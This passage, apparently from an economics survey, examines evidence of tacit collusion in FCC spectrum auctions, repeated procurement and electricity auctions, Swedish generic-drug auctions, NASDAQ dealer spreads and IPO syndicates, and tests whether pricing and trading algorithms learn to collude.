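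The lower prices the six bidders paid fit this explanation but do not prove it, because those companies may have been better at finding bargains or less willing to overpay. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence of signalling circumstantial.

### Fixed lists of bids and hidden names

The FCC responded with click-box bidding, in which companies choose from a short list of amounts instead of typing their own. They could no longer put a market number in the last digits of a bid, but they could still retaliate against rivals without using codes.

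Hiding the bidders' names would make retaliation harder, and the FCC considered it for its 2006 auction of licences for advanced wireless services (AWS-1). As a compromise, it decided to keep names visible if bidders were together eligible to buy at least three times as much spectrum as was on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed visible.

Retaliation continued after the rules changed. In *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Bajari and Yeo (2008) describe how Cavalier Wireless bid on Hawaii, where T-Mobile had been leading for about 60 rounds. T-Mobile immediately took back Hawaii and outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where it made no other bid in the auction. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

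Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that favoured hiding bidders' names, reported a study of the same auction by Gregory Rose. Using Cramton and Schwartz's method, Rose found 31 cases of retaliation, 13 of them immediately successful, and that the bidders who retaliated paid 41% less than the others. He calculated that the ratio would have been 2.89, low enough for the names to be hidden, without 11 qualified bidders that bid once or not at all. He had no evidence that anyone had recruited those bidders to raise the ratio.

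The FCC finally hid bidders' names in its 2008 auction of the 700 MHz band, showing only the highest bid on each licence. Some companies objected, including MetroPCS, which argued that small firms need to see who else is bidding so they can reassure lenders about what a licence is worth.

Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions held under different rules.

| | C block, 1995–96 | Auction 35, 2000–01 | AWS-1, 2006 | 700 MHz, 2008 |
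|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids from a fixed list | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names hidden | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bids at the minimum allowed | 51% | 99% | 99% | 99.97% |
| Bids more than 5% above the minimum | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Bidders raising their own highest bid | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Price per MHz per resident | $1.33 | $4.18 | $0.54 | $1.28 |

Unusually high bids, which bidders can use to intimidate rivals, became rare once the FCC introduced fixed lists of bid amounts. But the lists themselves limited such bids, offering at most three amounts per licence in 2008. Companies also raised their own highest bids more often in 2008 than in 2006, which does not fit a steady decline in signalling.

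Bajari and Yeo also checked whether price changes could explain why bidders switched between licences. If a company drops one licence and bids on another, the first should have become more expensive relative to the second. In 2008 nearly all switches passed this test after the early rounds, whereas many failed it in the first half of the C-block auction. A company can fail the test without colluding, for example because it has a limited budget or wants licences that are worth more together.

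The most useful evidence on hiding bidders' names is how often bidders retaliated. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, retaliation fell from 38 episodes in 2006 to 17 in 2008, although bidders made more than twice as many bids in 2008. The rate fell from about 23 episodes per 10,000 bids to about 5.

Many of the 17 episodes in 2008 must have been coincidences, since bidders could not see whom to punish. If coincidences were as common in 2006, they would explain only about 8 of that year's 38 episodes. Hiding names therefore probably reduced retaliation. Under the loosest definition of retaliation, however, the count fell only from 317 to 275, so the measured effect depends heavily on the definition.

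Comparing these auctions cannot show how much the rule changes affected prices. Prices were highest in Auction 35, when bidders' names were visible, but the auctions sold different frequencies to different companies at different stages of the mobile phone industry. The FCC also introduced minimum opening bids and restricted bid withdrawals after the C-block auction. A more reliable test would be to sell similar licences at the same time and hide bidders' names for a randomly chosen half of them.

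### Taking turns

Many public bodies hold auctions for the same goods or services month after month. Bidders can then collude by taking turns winning, which economists call bid rotation.

Suppose two firms meet every month in a sealed-bid auction for an item worth 1 to either of them. If they compete, they bid the price up to 1 and neither profits. If they take turns, one bids almost nothing and gains about 1, while the other stays out. The firm sitting out could slightly outbid its rival and gain about 1 immediately, but it would lose the profit from its future turns. If a profit of 1 next month is worth δ today, those turns are worth δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … = δ/(1 − δ²), so rotation holds if δ is at least 0.62. The threshold rises to 0.82 with four firms and 0.93 with ten, because each firm waits longer for its next turn.

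Rotation requires more patience when values vary. Suppose each firm privately draws a new random value between 0 and 1 every month. The firm sitting out will sometimes value the item at nearly 1, so it has as much to gain from cheating as before. It also has less to lose, since taking turns earns it an average of only 1/4 a month, compared with 1/6 from competing. The critical discount factor rises to about 0.91.

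In an open ascending auction, firms can collude by taking turns winning even if they don't care about future profits, because the firm whose turn it is can see a rival's bid and beat it. Zhang (2022), in *Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions*, credits this point to a 1985 paper by Robinson. This is a reason to prefer sealed bids when a few firms compete for the same contracts every year.

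Bid rotation is inefficient for the firms because the item sometimes goes to the one that values it less. In *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions* (2004), Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn show that bidders can do better than rotation even if they don't talk or pay each other. A firm that wins may have to sit out some later auctions, so it has reason to bid only when it values the item highly.

All these schemes require firms to treat each other differently depending on who has won. In *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*, Blume and Heidhues study bidders who see only the names of past winners and cannot single out a rival until it has won. They find that collusion is impossible if bidders never use names, but that very patient bidders can collude despite starting without names, because the early auctions reveal who is who. An auctioneer who hides names during the bidding but publishes the winners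 may therefore do little to stop rotation.

### Uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions

Alberta's electricity auction uses uniform pricing, so every accepted supplier receives the price of the most expensive offer needed. In a pay-as-bid auction, each accepted supplier receives the price it offered. England and Wales switched from uniform pricing to pay-as-bid, which the regulator expected to lower prices.

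*Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) finds that collusion is easier under uniform pricing than under pay-as-bid pricing. Firms can punish each other equally severely in both formats, but under uniform pricing they can arrange their offers so that cheating is less tempting.

Suppose buyers want 1 − P units of power at a price of P, and two suppliers can each produce up to 0.4 units at no cost. A monopolist would charge 0.5. In a pay-as-bid auction, both suppliers have to offer power at 0.5 to earn the full monopoly profit, but either can sell its full 0.4 units by slightly undercutting the other.

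Under uniform pricing, only one supplier has to offer at 0.5. The other offers at almost zero and sells its full 0.4 units at 0.5 each, so it has no reason to cheat. The supplier with the high offer sells only 0.1 units, but undercutting an offer near zero would not help it. Its best alternative is to cut its price to 0.3, sell 0.3 units and earn 0.09. The two swap roles every period.

| | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price |
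|---|---|---|
| Collusive profits | 0.125 each | 0.20 for the low offer, 0.05 for the high offer |
| Most a cheater can earn in one period | 0.20 | 0.20 for the low offer (no gain), 0.09 for the high offer |
| Profit per period during punishment | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.68 | 0.36 |

This method fails if each supplier can produce the whole monopoly quantity alone, because the low offer then leaves nothing for the other supplier to sell. *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* (Dechenaux and Kovenock, 2007) shows that firms can avoid this by offering less than they could produce.

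Suppose each of two suppliers could serve the entire market but offers only 1/4 of a unit, at a price near zero. If the auctioneer sets the price at which supply equals demand, the price is 0.5. The suppliers are playing the two-firm quantity game, in which cheating gains only 1/64. They have enough capacity to punish a cheater by driving profits to zero, so the critical discount factor is 1/9, or about 0.11, compared with 0.5 in a pay-as-bid auction.

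These results assume identical suppliers that know demand exactly, and sufficiently patient firms can collude under either format. The results still support the regulator's choice of pay-as-bid where collusion is the main worry. Under uniform pricing, Dechenaux and Kovenock's analysis also gives operators a reason to investigate when a supplier withholds available capacity.

### Sweden's monthly drug auctions

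Sweden has held monthly auctions for generic drugs since 2009. Manufacturers submit prices, and the cheapest product becomes the "product of the month", for which patients get the maximum reimbursement. When a product with competitors newly wins, it gains 33 percentage points of market share on average. Earlier research found that drug spending fell substantially in the scheme's first years.

Each pack size has its own auction, and pharmacists may not replace one size with another. Le and Toivanen (2026), in *Competition or Collusion?*, examine whether manufacturers avoid competing by staying out of the auctions for each other's sizes. They give this example of a single drug at one strength.

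| Pills per pack | Average number of firms | Price per pill (kronor) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 0.55 | 28% |
| 250 | 1 | 2.53 | 25% |
| 500 | 1 | 2.69 | 45% |

One firm sold the 500-pill pack and another sold the 250-pill pack. In 22% of the 1,328 markets that Le and Toivanen examined, at least two firms were each the only seller of a pack size at some point.

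The firms could be colluding, with each staying out because it fears that the other would retaliate. But each may simply expect competition after entry to be so fierce that entering would not pay. Le and Toivanen estimated what the firms would earn in each case. The firm with the 500-pill pack earned about 604,000 kronor a month. If it entered the 250-pill auction by surprise, it would earn 677,000 in the first month. If its rival then entered the 500-pill auction for good, its profit would fall to 41,000. The critical discount factor for this firm is therefore

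(677 − 604)/(677 − 41) ≈ 0.12

per month, so even a very impatient firm would stay out.

That shows the firms could sustain collusion, but the evidence that they did is weaker. On Le and Toivanen's figures, the firm with the 500-pill pack would gain about 1,800 kronor a month by entering the other's auction, and the other firm would gain about 4,900 by doing the same, after both had adjusted their prices but before any cost of entry. Le and Toivanen conclude that competing firms would have entered, because they put the cost of offering another pack size at only 127 kronor a month. If the true cost were above about 5,000 kronor a month, or roughly $500, both firms would have had reason to stay out even without fear of retaliation.

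In a second market, the same two firms divided pack sizes for only eight months before one of them gave up its monopoly. Le and Toivanen estimate that this arrangement earned both firms less than competing would have, and suggest it was a failed experiment with collusion.

### When firms do not know each other's costs

Firms may lack the information they need for full collusion, which means earning the highest possible joint profit. Suppose two firms can bid each month for a contract that pays at most 10. Each firm's cost is 4 or 6 with equal probability, changes from month to month, and is known only to that firm. Preparing a bid costs another 1. To maximise joint profit, only the firm with the lower cost should prepare a bid, or just one of them if their costs are equal.

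Firms that cannot talk cannot achieve this, however patient they are, because neither knows the other's cost when it decides whether to bid. A firm with a cost of 4 must always bid, in case its rival's cost is 6. When both have a cost of 4, both bid, which wastes one preparation cost. They can still collude by taking turns, but less profitably.

Patra and Sekiguchi (2021), in *Full Collusion with Entry and Incomplete Information*, ask whether firms can solve the problem by talking. Suppose the firms report their costs and toss a coin when the reports match. A firm with a cost of 6 then wins a quarter of the time if it tells the truth and three quarters of the time if it claims a cost of 4. As the only bidder, it would charge 10 whichever cost it reported, so its rival cannot detect the lie. They conclude that full collusion fails at every discount factor in cases like this. It can succeed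 if a low-cost firm would charge a different price than a high-cost firm would, because a liar would have to charge the low-cost firm's price and might lose money.

The proof assumes that an undetected lie has no effect on later profits, but firms could design their scheme so that it does. If one firm reports a cost of 4 and the other a cost of 6, they could favour the second firm in later months when their reports match. Claiming a low cost would then reduce a firm's later profits whether or not the claim was true. In this example, full collusion becomes possible again when δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. The impossibility result is therefore convincing for firms that cannot talk, but not for a cartel that keeps records of past reports.

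### Reserve prices, lot sizes and new bidders

A reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay, limits what colluding bidders can gain. Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and they collude perfectly, so the one with the higher value pays only the reserve price r. The seller earns r(1 − r²) on average, which is highest at a reserve of about 0.58. That reserve brings in 0.38 on average, compared with nothing if there is no reserve, and 0.33 if there is no reserve but the bidders compete. However, the item goes unsold a third of the time.

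A reserve price may not make collusion harder to sustain. If both bidders always value the item at 1, a reserve of 0.6 cuts the gain from cheating and the profit from each future turn by the same proportion, so rotation still requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.62. Zhang studies bidders who have private values and can talk to and pay each other, and finds that the best reserve does not simply rise with their patience. At some discount factors a high reserve deters collusion enough to be worth the lost sales, while at others the seller does better to tolerate collusion and sell more often.

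Sweden's price ceilings for drugs work like reserve prices. In the market where two firms were each the only seller of one pack size, both charged the ceiling or close to it. The regulator had based the ceilings on the original branded drug's past prices, and allowed 2.69 kronor per pill in the 500-pill pack but 1.08 in the 100-pill pack. Applying the lower ceiling to both would have cut the price of the larger pack by 60%. The reduced price would still have been well above Le and Toivanen's estimate of the larger pack's marginal cost, 0.37 kronor per pill.

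Larger lots leave bidders with fewer pieces to divide. Cramton and Schwartz thought that the small markets in the DEF auction made it easier to split the licences. Lot size and timing also affect how much patience collusion requires. If an agency auctions one contract a month and two firms take turns, they need a monthly discount factor δ of at least 0.62. If it instead auctions two contracts together every second month and each firm takes one, they need at least 0.71. If it combines the two into a single contract every second month and the firms take turns, they need at least 0.79.

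Established firms are patient enough to meet all three thresholds. Selling two contracts on the same day may even help firms reach an understanding, since each can win one. Larger contracts can also exclude small bidders.

Attracting more bidders makes every collusive scheme harder. Granlund and Rudholm (2023) found that collusion in the Swedish auctions was less likely when more firms took part, and more likely when the firms also met in other markets. Cramton and Schwartz recommended extending the discounts for small bidders from the F block to the D and E blocks. Lowering entry costs should also help, because high entry costs discourage newcomers and, in Patra and Sekiguchi's model, make full collusion easier.

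But rules that intensify competition can also drive firms away. Le and Toivanen simulated a reform that let several small packs replace a large one, so that a firm that was the only seller of one pack size would have to compete with sellers of other sizes. Prices fell by about half in the market where the firms appeared to be colluding. In the other market, both firms withdrew the packs that only they had sold, and prices rose by about 7%. Sweden's regulator proposed a narrower version of this reform in 2020, for pharmacies that prepare individual doses for elderly patients, but it never took effect.

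## Did changes to securities trading rules work?

Trading costs on NASDAQ, an American stock market, fell after regulators changed its rules in 1997. The regulators phased in the changes a few stocks at a time, so their effect is easier to measure than that of the FCC's changes to spectrum auctions. It is harder to say how much of the fall came from weaker collusion, because economists disagree about whether NASDAQ's dealers had been colluding.

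### How dealers earn the spread

In a dealer market, investors trade with professional dealers instead of directly with each other. Each dealer posts a bid, the price at which it will buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which it will sell one. The difference is the dealer's spread. A dealer that buys at $20 and sells at $20.25 earns 25 cents, which has to cover its costs and the risk that the price moves while it holds the share. The inside spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask across all dealers, and most small investors trade at those two prices.

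In the early 1990s, dozens of dealers might quote the same NASDAQ stock. They interacted every trading day and could see each other's names and quotes on a screen, so if one offered a better price, the others would notice immediately.

US share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* traces this to the time when people split Spanish dollars into "pieces of eight".

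### The missing odd eighths

In 1994, the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded NASDAQ stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the inside spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 at a 12.5-cent spread.

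When odd-eighth quotes did appear, they typically lasted less than two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). Christie and Schultz had no conclusive proof of collusion but could find no other plausible explanation. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran NASDAQ, replied that many of its stocks were volatile and thinly traded, so dealers needed wide spreads.

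The day after the article appeared on 26 May 1994, spreads in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft fell by nearly 50%, and Apple's followed one trading day later. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft had started using odd eighths in unison. The dealers' costs are unlikely to have fallen enough overnight to explain the narrower spreads.

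The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, then investigated and found that dealers followed a convention. They quoted a stock only in even eighths if their own spreads in it were 75 cents or more, and in both odd and even eighths if their spreads were narrower. (A dealer's own spread is usually wider than the inside spread, because the best bid and the best ask tend to come from different dealers.) More than 80% of over 3,200 stocks followed this pattern.

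Several traders testified that senior colleagues had taught them the convention. It gave dozens of dealers a simple plan, so they did not need to discuss each stock. But investigators also obtained recordings of traders asking rivals to move their prices or scolding them for "breaking the spread". The arrangement therefore falls somewhere between tacit and explicit collusion.

On Instinet, a private system where brokers and large investors traded anonymously, the same dealers used odd eighths about as often as even ones, including for stocks that they quoted only in even eighths on NASDAQ. The SEC concluded that the convention was "not the result of natural economic forces".

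### Price steps and preferred dealers

Wide spreads can also persist without any threat of retaliation. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, show that competition may not drive spreads down to cost when a market has a minimum price step.

Suppose it costs a dealer 10 cents a share to buy from one investor and sell to another. Five dealers quote the same stock, and all orders go to the dealer with the narrowest spread or are split equally among those tied for it. If all five quote a spread of 25 cents, each earns (25 − 10)/5 = 3 cents for every share that investors trade. A dealer that narrowed its spread to 12.5 cents would win every order but earn only 2.5 cents a share, so it has no reason to narrow it.

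A spread of 12.5 cents is also an equilibrium, since no dealer can go lower without making a loss. Dealers can settle on the wider spread by avoiding odd eighths. If the minimum step were 6.25 cents, a dealer could narrow its spread from 25 cents to 18.75 and earn 8.75 cents a share. The wider spread would then not last unless the dealers feared retaliation.

*Tick Size, Spreads, and Liquidity* (Bessembinder, 2000) studied stocks trading near $10, the price below which NASDAQ allowed smaller price steps. Spreads were two to four cents narrower with the smaller steps, and narrowed most in stocks whose dealers avoided quoting odd eighths of a dollar.

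In this example, the price step alone cannot protect the wide spread if there are ten dealers, because each earns 1.5 cents by sharing the orders and could earn 2.5 cents by undercutting. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offers an explanation that also works with many dealers. Brokers could send an order to a preferred dealer that didn't have the best quote but had promised to match the best price, and virtually all dealers had made this promise. Brokers chose dealers that they had a business relationship with or that paid them for orders.

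If brokers send half of all orders to preferred dealers, divided equally among the ten, a dealer that narrows its spread wins only the other half. With its usual tenth of the preferred orders, it gets 55% of the total and earns 0.55 × 2.5 = 1.375 cents, so it does better to leave its spread unchanged.

This kind of routing reduces πD, the profit of a firm that deviates, in the condition δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πP). Here πC is 1.5, and πP is 0.25 if a price war narrows the spread to 12.5 cents.

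| Share of orders sent to preferred dealers | Profit from narrowing the spread (cents) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 1.94 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 1.60 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1.38 | None: undercutting never pays |

In the last row, the dealers keep the spread wide without fearing retaliation, so they are not tacitly colluding. But investors pay just as much as they would under collusion, and a rule that sent more orders to the dealer with the best quote would help in both cases by raising πD.

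### How well the rival explanations fit

Godek correctly predicted whether dealers avoided odd eighths for 87% of 2,486 stocks, using only each stock's price, trading volume, volatility and market value. He saw this as evidence against collusion. But the convention applied to stocks with wide dealer spreads, and spreads depend on much the same characteristics, so one would also expect this result if the dealers were colluding.

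Order routing could also explain why dealers offered better prices on Instinet, where a better price was more likely to win the trade. But it does not explain why they changed their quotes so sharply once their own spreads reached 75 cents. Dealers would also have had little reason to scold each other for narrowing the spread if none of them expected to gain from doing so.

Stocks that left NASDAQ for the New York or American stock exchange offer another test. If a stock had a wide spread because it was expensive to trade, its spread should have stayed relatively wide after the move. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, followed 472 such stocks and found that spreads fell much further for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths.

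Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, re-examined this result with more stocks. He argued that stocks already trading at the minimum spread of one eighth biased the comparison because their spreads could not narrow further. When he excluded these stocks and 21 others with spreads of $1.50 or more, spreads fell more in the stocks whose dealers had used odd eighths than in the others.

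The objection about minimum spreads is reasonable, but the stocks Benston dropped for this reason were also the ones in which dealers seemed to compete hardest. Without them, little remains of the competitive group Barclay wanted for comparison. Barclay consulted for investors suing the dealers, and Benston had earlier reviewed the collusion research for the NASD. The *Journal of Financial Economics*, which published Barclay's article, rejected Benston's.

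Collusion seems the most likely explanation for at least part of the wide spreads, because it accounts for the convention and the phone calls as well as the quotes. But price steps and order routing probably made the convention much easier to maintain, since they reduced the gain from breaking it.

### The 1997 order-handling rules

The order-handling rules, which the SEC (1997) began to put into effect on NASDAQ that January, made two main changes:

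- Investors could compete with dealers. An investor can place a limit order, which is an offer to trade at a stated price or better. Dealers previously did not have to show these orders to the market. Now, a dealer that received one at a better price than its own quote had to fill it immediately, display it or pass it to an electronic network.
- The better prices that dealers posted on private networks such as Instinet now appeared among NASDAQ's public quotes, without the dealers' names.

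Brokers could still send orders to preferred dealers, so the rules did not fully restore dealers' incentive to undercut each other. But an investor who wants to sell a share loses nothing by narrowing the spread and has no reason to fear retaliation from dealers. Once an investor's order became the best public quote, dealers who had promised to match the best price had to match it.

The rules took effect for 50 stocks on 20 January 1997 and for another 50 on 10 February. Michael Barclay, William Christie and three colleagues studied these 100 stocks in 1999 and found that the inside spread fell by about 30%. The effective spread, which uses the prices investors actually paid, also fell by about 30%.

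Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) studied the effect of anonymity more closely in *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency*, using every quote from the ten largest dealers and four electronic networks in 87 stocks over ten trading days in September 1997. By then the minimum price step was a sixteenth of a dollar, so they counted quotes in odd sixteenths. The table compares quotes under the dealers' own names with those on Instinet and Bloomberg Tradebook, the two networks that dealers preferred.

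| Share of quotes on odd sixteenths | Dealers' names shown | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| All quotes | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Quotes at the best price | 11.5% | 36.2% |
| Quotes alone at the best price | 11.7% | 49.1% |

The best bid or ask was available only on one or more of these four networks 19% of the time. Dealers had to pay to post orders there, while quoting under their own names was free. Simaan and colleagues conclude that the dealers were paying to avoid retaliation, and that spreads would narrow further if all quotes were anonymous.

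The comparison in the last row is less clear-cut than it looks. If named dealers mostly quote even sixteenths, an anonymous quote on an odd sixteenth is especially likely to be alone at the best price. Across all quotes, named and anonymous dealers hardly differed in how often they were alone at the best price. When they were, they had got there by narrowing the spread, rather than because others moved away, about as often with their names shown (12.1%) as without (13.8%).

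Dealers may also want anonymity for reasons unrelated to collusion. A dealer known to serve well-informed investors might hide its name when it resells shares it bought from them, so that other traders don't infer anything from the sale. Simaan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also could not see who placed each anonymous order, so they inferred from each network's usual customers that most orders came from dealers. One of the three researchers chaired a company that provided software and services for electronic trading, and an association of electronic traders funded another's research.

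Even so, these findings fit evidence from spectrum auctions, where retaliation probably fell after the FCC hid bidders' names. In both markets, participants could still see the best price but could no longer tell who had offered it, so they didn't know whom to punish.

### Separating the rules from publicity and lawsuits

Spreads might have fallen even without the new rules, because dealers had been under legal and public pressure since 1994. Investors sued them soon after the newspaper reports, and the dealers eventually settled for about $1 billion.

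The US government also sued 24 dealers in July 1996 for agreeing to fix prices, and settled the case at the same time. The settlement, set out in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), prohibited the dealers from harassing or refusing to trade with rivals because they had narrowed a spread. Each firm had to record 3.5% of its traders' working hours, up to 70 hours a week, and have compliance staff listen to the tapes. The dealers admitted nothing, and under the settlement parallel conduct alone would not count as a violation.

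Publicity seems to have had a large effect on a few stocks and little effect on the rest. Among the 2,182 stocks that Godek tracked through 1993 and 1994, the number with frequent odd-eighth quotes rose from 811 in May 1994 to 834 in June, a normal increase for the period, though it reached 1,005 by December. Godek adds that prices have fallen around the time of other antitrust lawsuits even when courts later cleared the firms, so the sudden fall in a few stocks does not prove that their dealers had colluded.

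Dealers could also go back to avoiding odd eighths. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) studied 67 stocks in which dealers started using odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. Dealers often switched in less than a day, and spreads changed substantially when they did. This is what one would expect if dealers were moving between two equilibria, as in the five-dealer example.

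The timing of the new rules is the best evidence that they had an effect of their own. Spreads fell in one group of stocks in January 1997 and in another in February, when the rules took effect for each group. The settlement and the lawsuits concerned NASDAQ as a whole, so they cannot easily explain this pattern. The smaller price step, introduced on 2 June, seems to have made the rules more effective. Electronic networks alone offered the best price about 8% of the time in the weeks after 24 February, and 14% to 18% of the time in the first 50 stocks between June and August.

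The effect of the lawsuits is harder to isolate. Dealers who knew that compliance staff might be listening to their calls may have competed more under the new rules than they otherwise would have. But the pressure on price-cutters persisted. As late as November 1998, NASDAQ's regulator disciplined a trader for harassing a dealer who had narrowed a spread.

The fall in spreads also does not show how much dealers had been colluding, because investors' limit orders would have narrowed spreads even if dealers had kept them wide only because of order routing. The rules worked as a remedy for high trading costs, whatever the cause.

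### When rivals refuse to work with a price-cutter

Benston doubted that dealers could have colluded successfully, partly because more than 500 firms could start quoting any NASDAQ stock with two days' notice. More sellers make collusion harder in the ordinary pricing game, but they can make it easier if rivals also need each other's help to do the work.

*Collusion in Markets with Syndication* (Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues, 2017) studies initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. The investment bank that wins the job usually invites rivals into a syndicate to share the work. Since the 1990s, US banks have mostly charged 7% of the proceeds for offerings of $20 million to $100 million, although the four largest together had only 40% to 50% of the market.

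In their model, n identical banks, each with 1/n of the industry's capacity, bid for one job in each period. A bank's costs rise steeply as it takes on more of the job. In the numerical example, the job costs 1 in total if all the banks share it, but n if one bank does it alone. The client will pay up to 25, and the discount factor δ is 0.75.

If a bank undercuts the collusive price p, the others refuse to join its syndicate. It then earns p − n once and nothing afterwards. By keeping to the collusive price, it would earn its share of the profit, (p − 1)/n, in every period. Collusion therefore holds if

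p − n ≤ (p − 1)/(n(1 − δ)).

| Number of banks | Highest price they can sustain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 8 | 15 |
| 12 | 17.5 |
| 21 | 25 |

Five or more banks with this δ could not sustain any price above cost without syndicates, but with them even 21 banks can charge the full 25. Each bank has so little capacity that doing the job alone would cost it 21, so a price-cutter boycotted by the other banks would earn only about 4, once. Its discounted share of the collusive profit is worth slightly more, about 4.6. The boycott lowers πD, as the routing of orders did on NASDAQ.

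The price-cutter would offer its rivals generous fees to join, so they need a reason to refuse. In the model, banks that refuse earn higher profits later, and those profits increase with the fee they turned down. If any bank accepts, all of them price at cost from then on. Twenty-one banks seem unlikely to settle on such a plan without talking.

Hatfield and colleagues show that collusion is possible in this market, but they don't show that it occurs. Some economists believe the standard 7% fee is an efficient contract, while others point out that US fees are well above European ones. The threat of a boycott would also be weak if a large bank could handle a small offering cheaply on its own.

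NASDAQ dealers relied on each other too, because they often resold shares to other dealers. The SEC's investigation found that some refused to trade with rivals who had narrowed a spread. Anonymous trading makes this punishment difficult, because dealers cannot tell whose orders to refuse. A bank assembling a syndicate cannot hide its name from the rivals it invites, so an operator would have to ban boycotts directly, as the NASDAQ settlement did. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a bank can have many legitimate reasons to turn down a job.

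### Traders that learn

It is unclear whether such rules would still work with trading programs that learn from experience. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) models a dealer and an investor who repeatedly trade the same asset. The dealer sets how far each trade moves the price, and the investor decides how much to trade. Each adjusts its strategy to increase its immediate wealth, meaning its cash plus its holdings valued at the latest market price.

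Both own some of the asset, so both become richer on paper when its price rises. They learn to let purchases push the price up while sales leave it almost unchanged, and the price climbs further above the competitive benchmark. If each starts with $1 in cash and one share worth $1, a doubling of the price raises their combined wealth from $4 to $6, although they still have two shares and $2 in cash between them.

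Foscari and colleagues call this tacit collusion, but neither trader looks beyond the current round, so the threat of retaliation cannot deter them. Hiding traders' names would therefore not remove the incentive to push up the price. Rules on price manipulation, or on how firms value their holdings, seem more relevant. The model has only one dealer and one investor, and Foscari and colleagues tested neither exchange rules nor traders that plan ahead.

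Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market that is closer to the theory of repeated games. In it, several Q-learning programs have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade on it aggressively, the price quickly reflects the information and their profits shrink. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have in competition.

The programs did so in two ways, depending on how much other investors' trades moved the price at random. When there was little of this noise, a program could infer from the price that a rival had traded too much, and the programs learned to punish this with a version of Green and Porter's trigger-price strategy. When there was a lot of noise, they could not monitor each other, but they all learned from chance losses to avoid aggressive trading.

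These results bear mainly on how much an exchange should reveal about orders and trades. Making prices less informative about rivals' trades could prevent the programs from punishing each other. But it could also make their experience noisier, which could lead them to avoid aggressive trading for the other reason. An exchange testing a disclosure rule on such programs would need to check how the rule affects their trading profits, as well as whether they still retaliate.

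## Do pricing algorithms collude as the theory predicts?

Pricing programs resemble the sellers in repeated-game theory more closely than human managers do. They can change prices every few minutes, which in effect makes them very patient. At a yearly interest rate of 10%, a seller that reprices every five minutes has a δ of about 0.999999. Programs also don't meet to agree on a plan. In simulations they often charge high prices, but it is less clear that the threat of punishment keeps those prices high.

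### Learned punishment or poor learning

In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the simulations that started the debate. Two Q-learning programs sold similar products, and each had access to the prices from the previous period. Without being programmed to collude, they learned to charge well above the one-shot equilibrium price. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both later returned to the high price, much as a penal code prescribes. When Sivachandran and Paleja ran the same set-up, the programs' profits ended 88% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium level to the full-collusion level.

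Other researchers doubt this interpretation. A 2022 re-examination by Arnoud den Boer and others, quoted in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such programs systematically learn to collude. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed in 2023 that programs can reach similar prices simply because they experiment too little.

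Suppose, for example, that two sellers each have a cost of 6 and use a program that charges either 9 or 10. The seller with the lower price sells one unit, and they split that sale equally if their prices match. Each program records only what each price has earned. It last tried 9 when its rival was also charging 9, so it values that price at 1.5. Both programs now charge 10 and earn 2 each. Either would earn 3 by charging 9, but both have stopped experimenting, so neither tries 9 again and corrects its estimate. The price stays at 10 even though neither program can punish a price cut, since neither keeps a record of its rival's behaviour.

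Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls these outcomes statistical mistakes. He cites work by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, who compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also learn what other prices would have earned. Only the first kind ended up with high prices.

The two explanations predict different results in three tests.

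| Test | If threats keep prices high | If poor learning keeps prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price | Rivals cut sharply, then return to the high price | Rivals show no such pattern |
| Retrain the programs without memory or concern for the future | Prices fall | Prices stay high |
| Tell the programs what other prices would have earned | Prices can stay high | Prices fall |

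The first test needs care because sellers that aren't colluding also lower their prices when a rival does. Suppose a seller with no costs sells 2.5 − p + 0.4q units when it charges p and its rival charges q. Its most profitable price today is (2.5 + 0.4q)/2, which falls by 0.2 if the rival cuts its price by 1, so only a response larger than 0.2 is a sign of punishment.

### Punishment in simulated power markets

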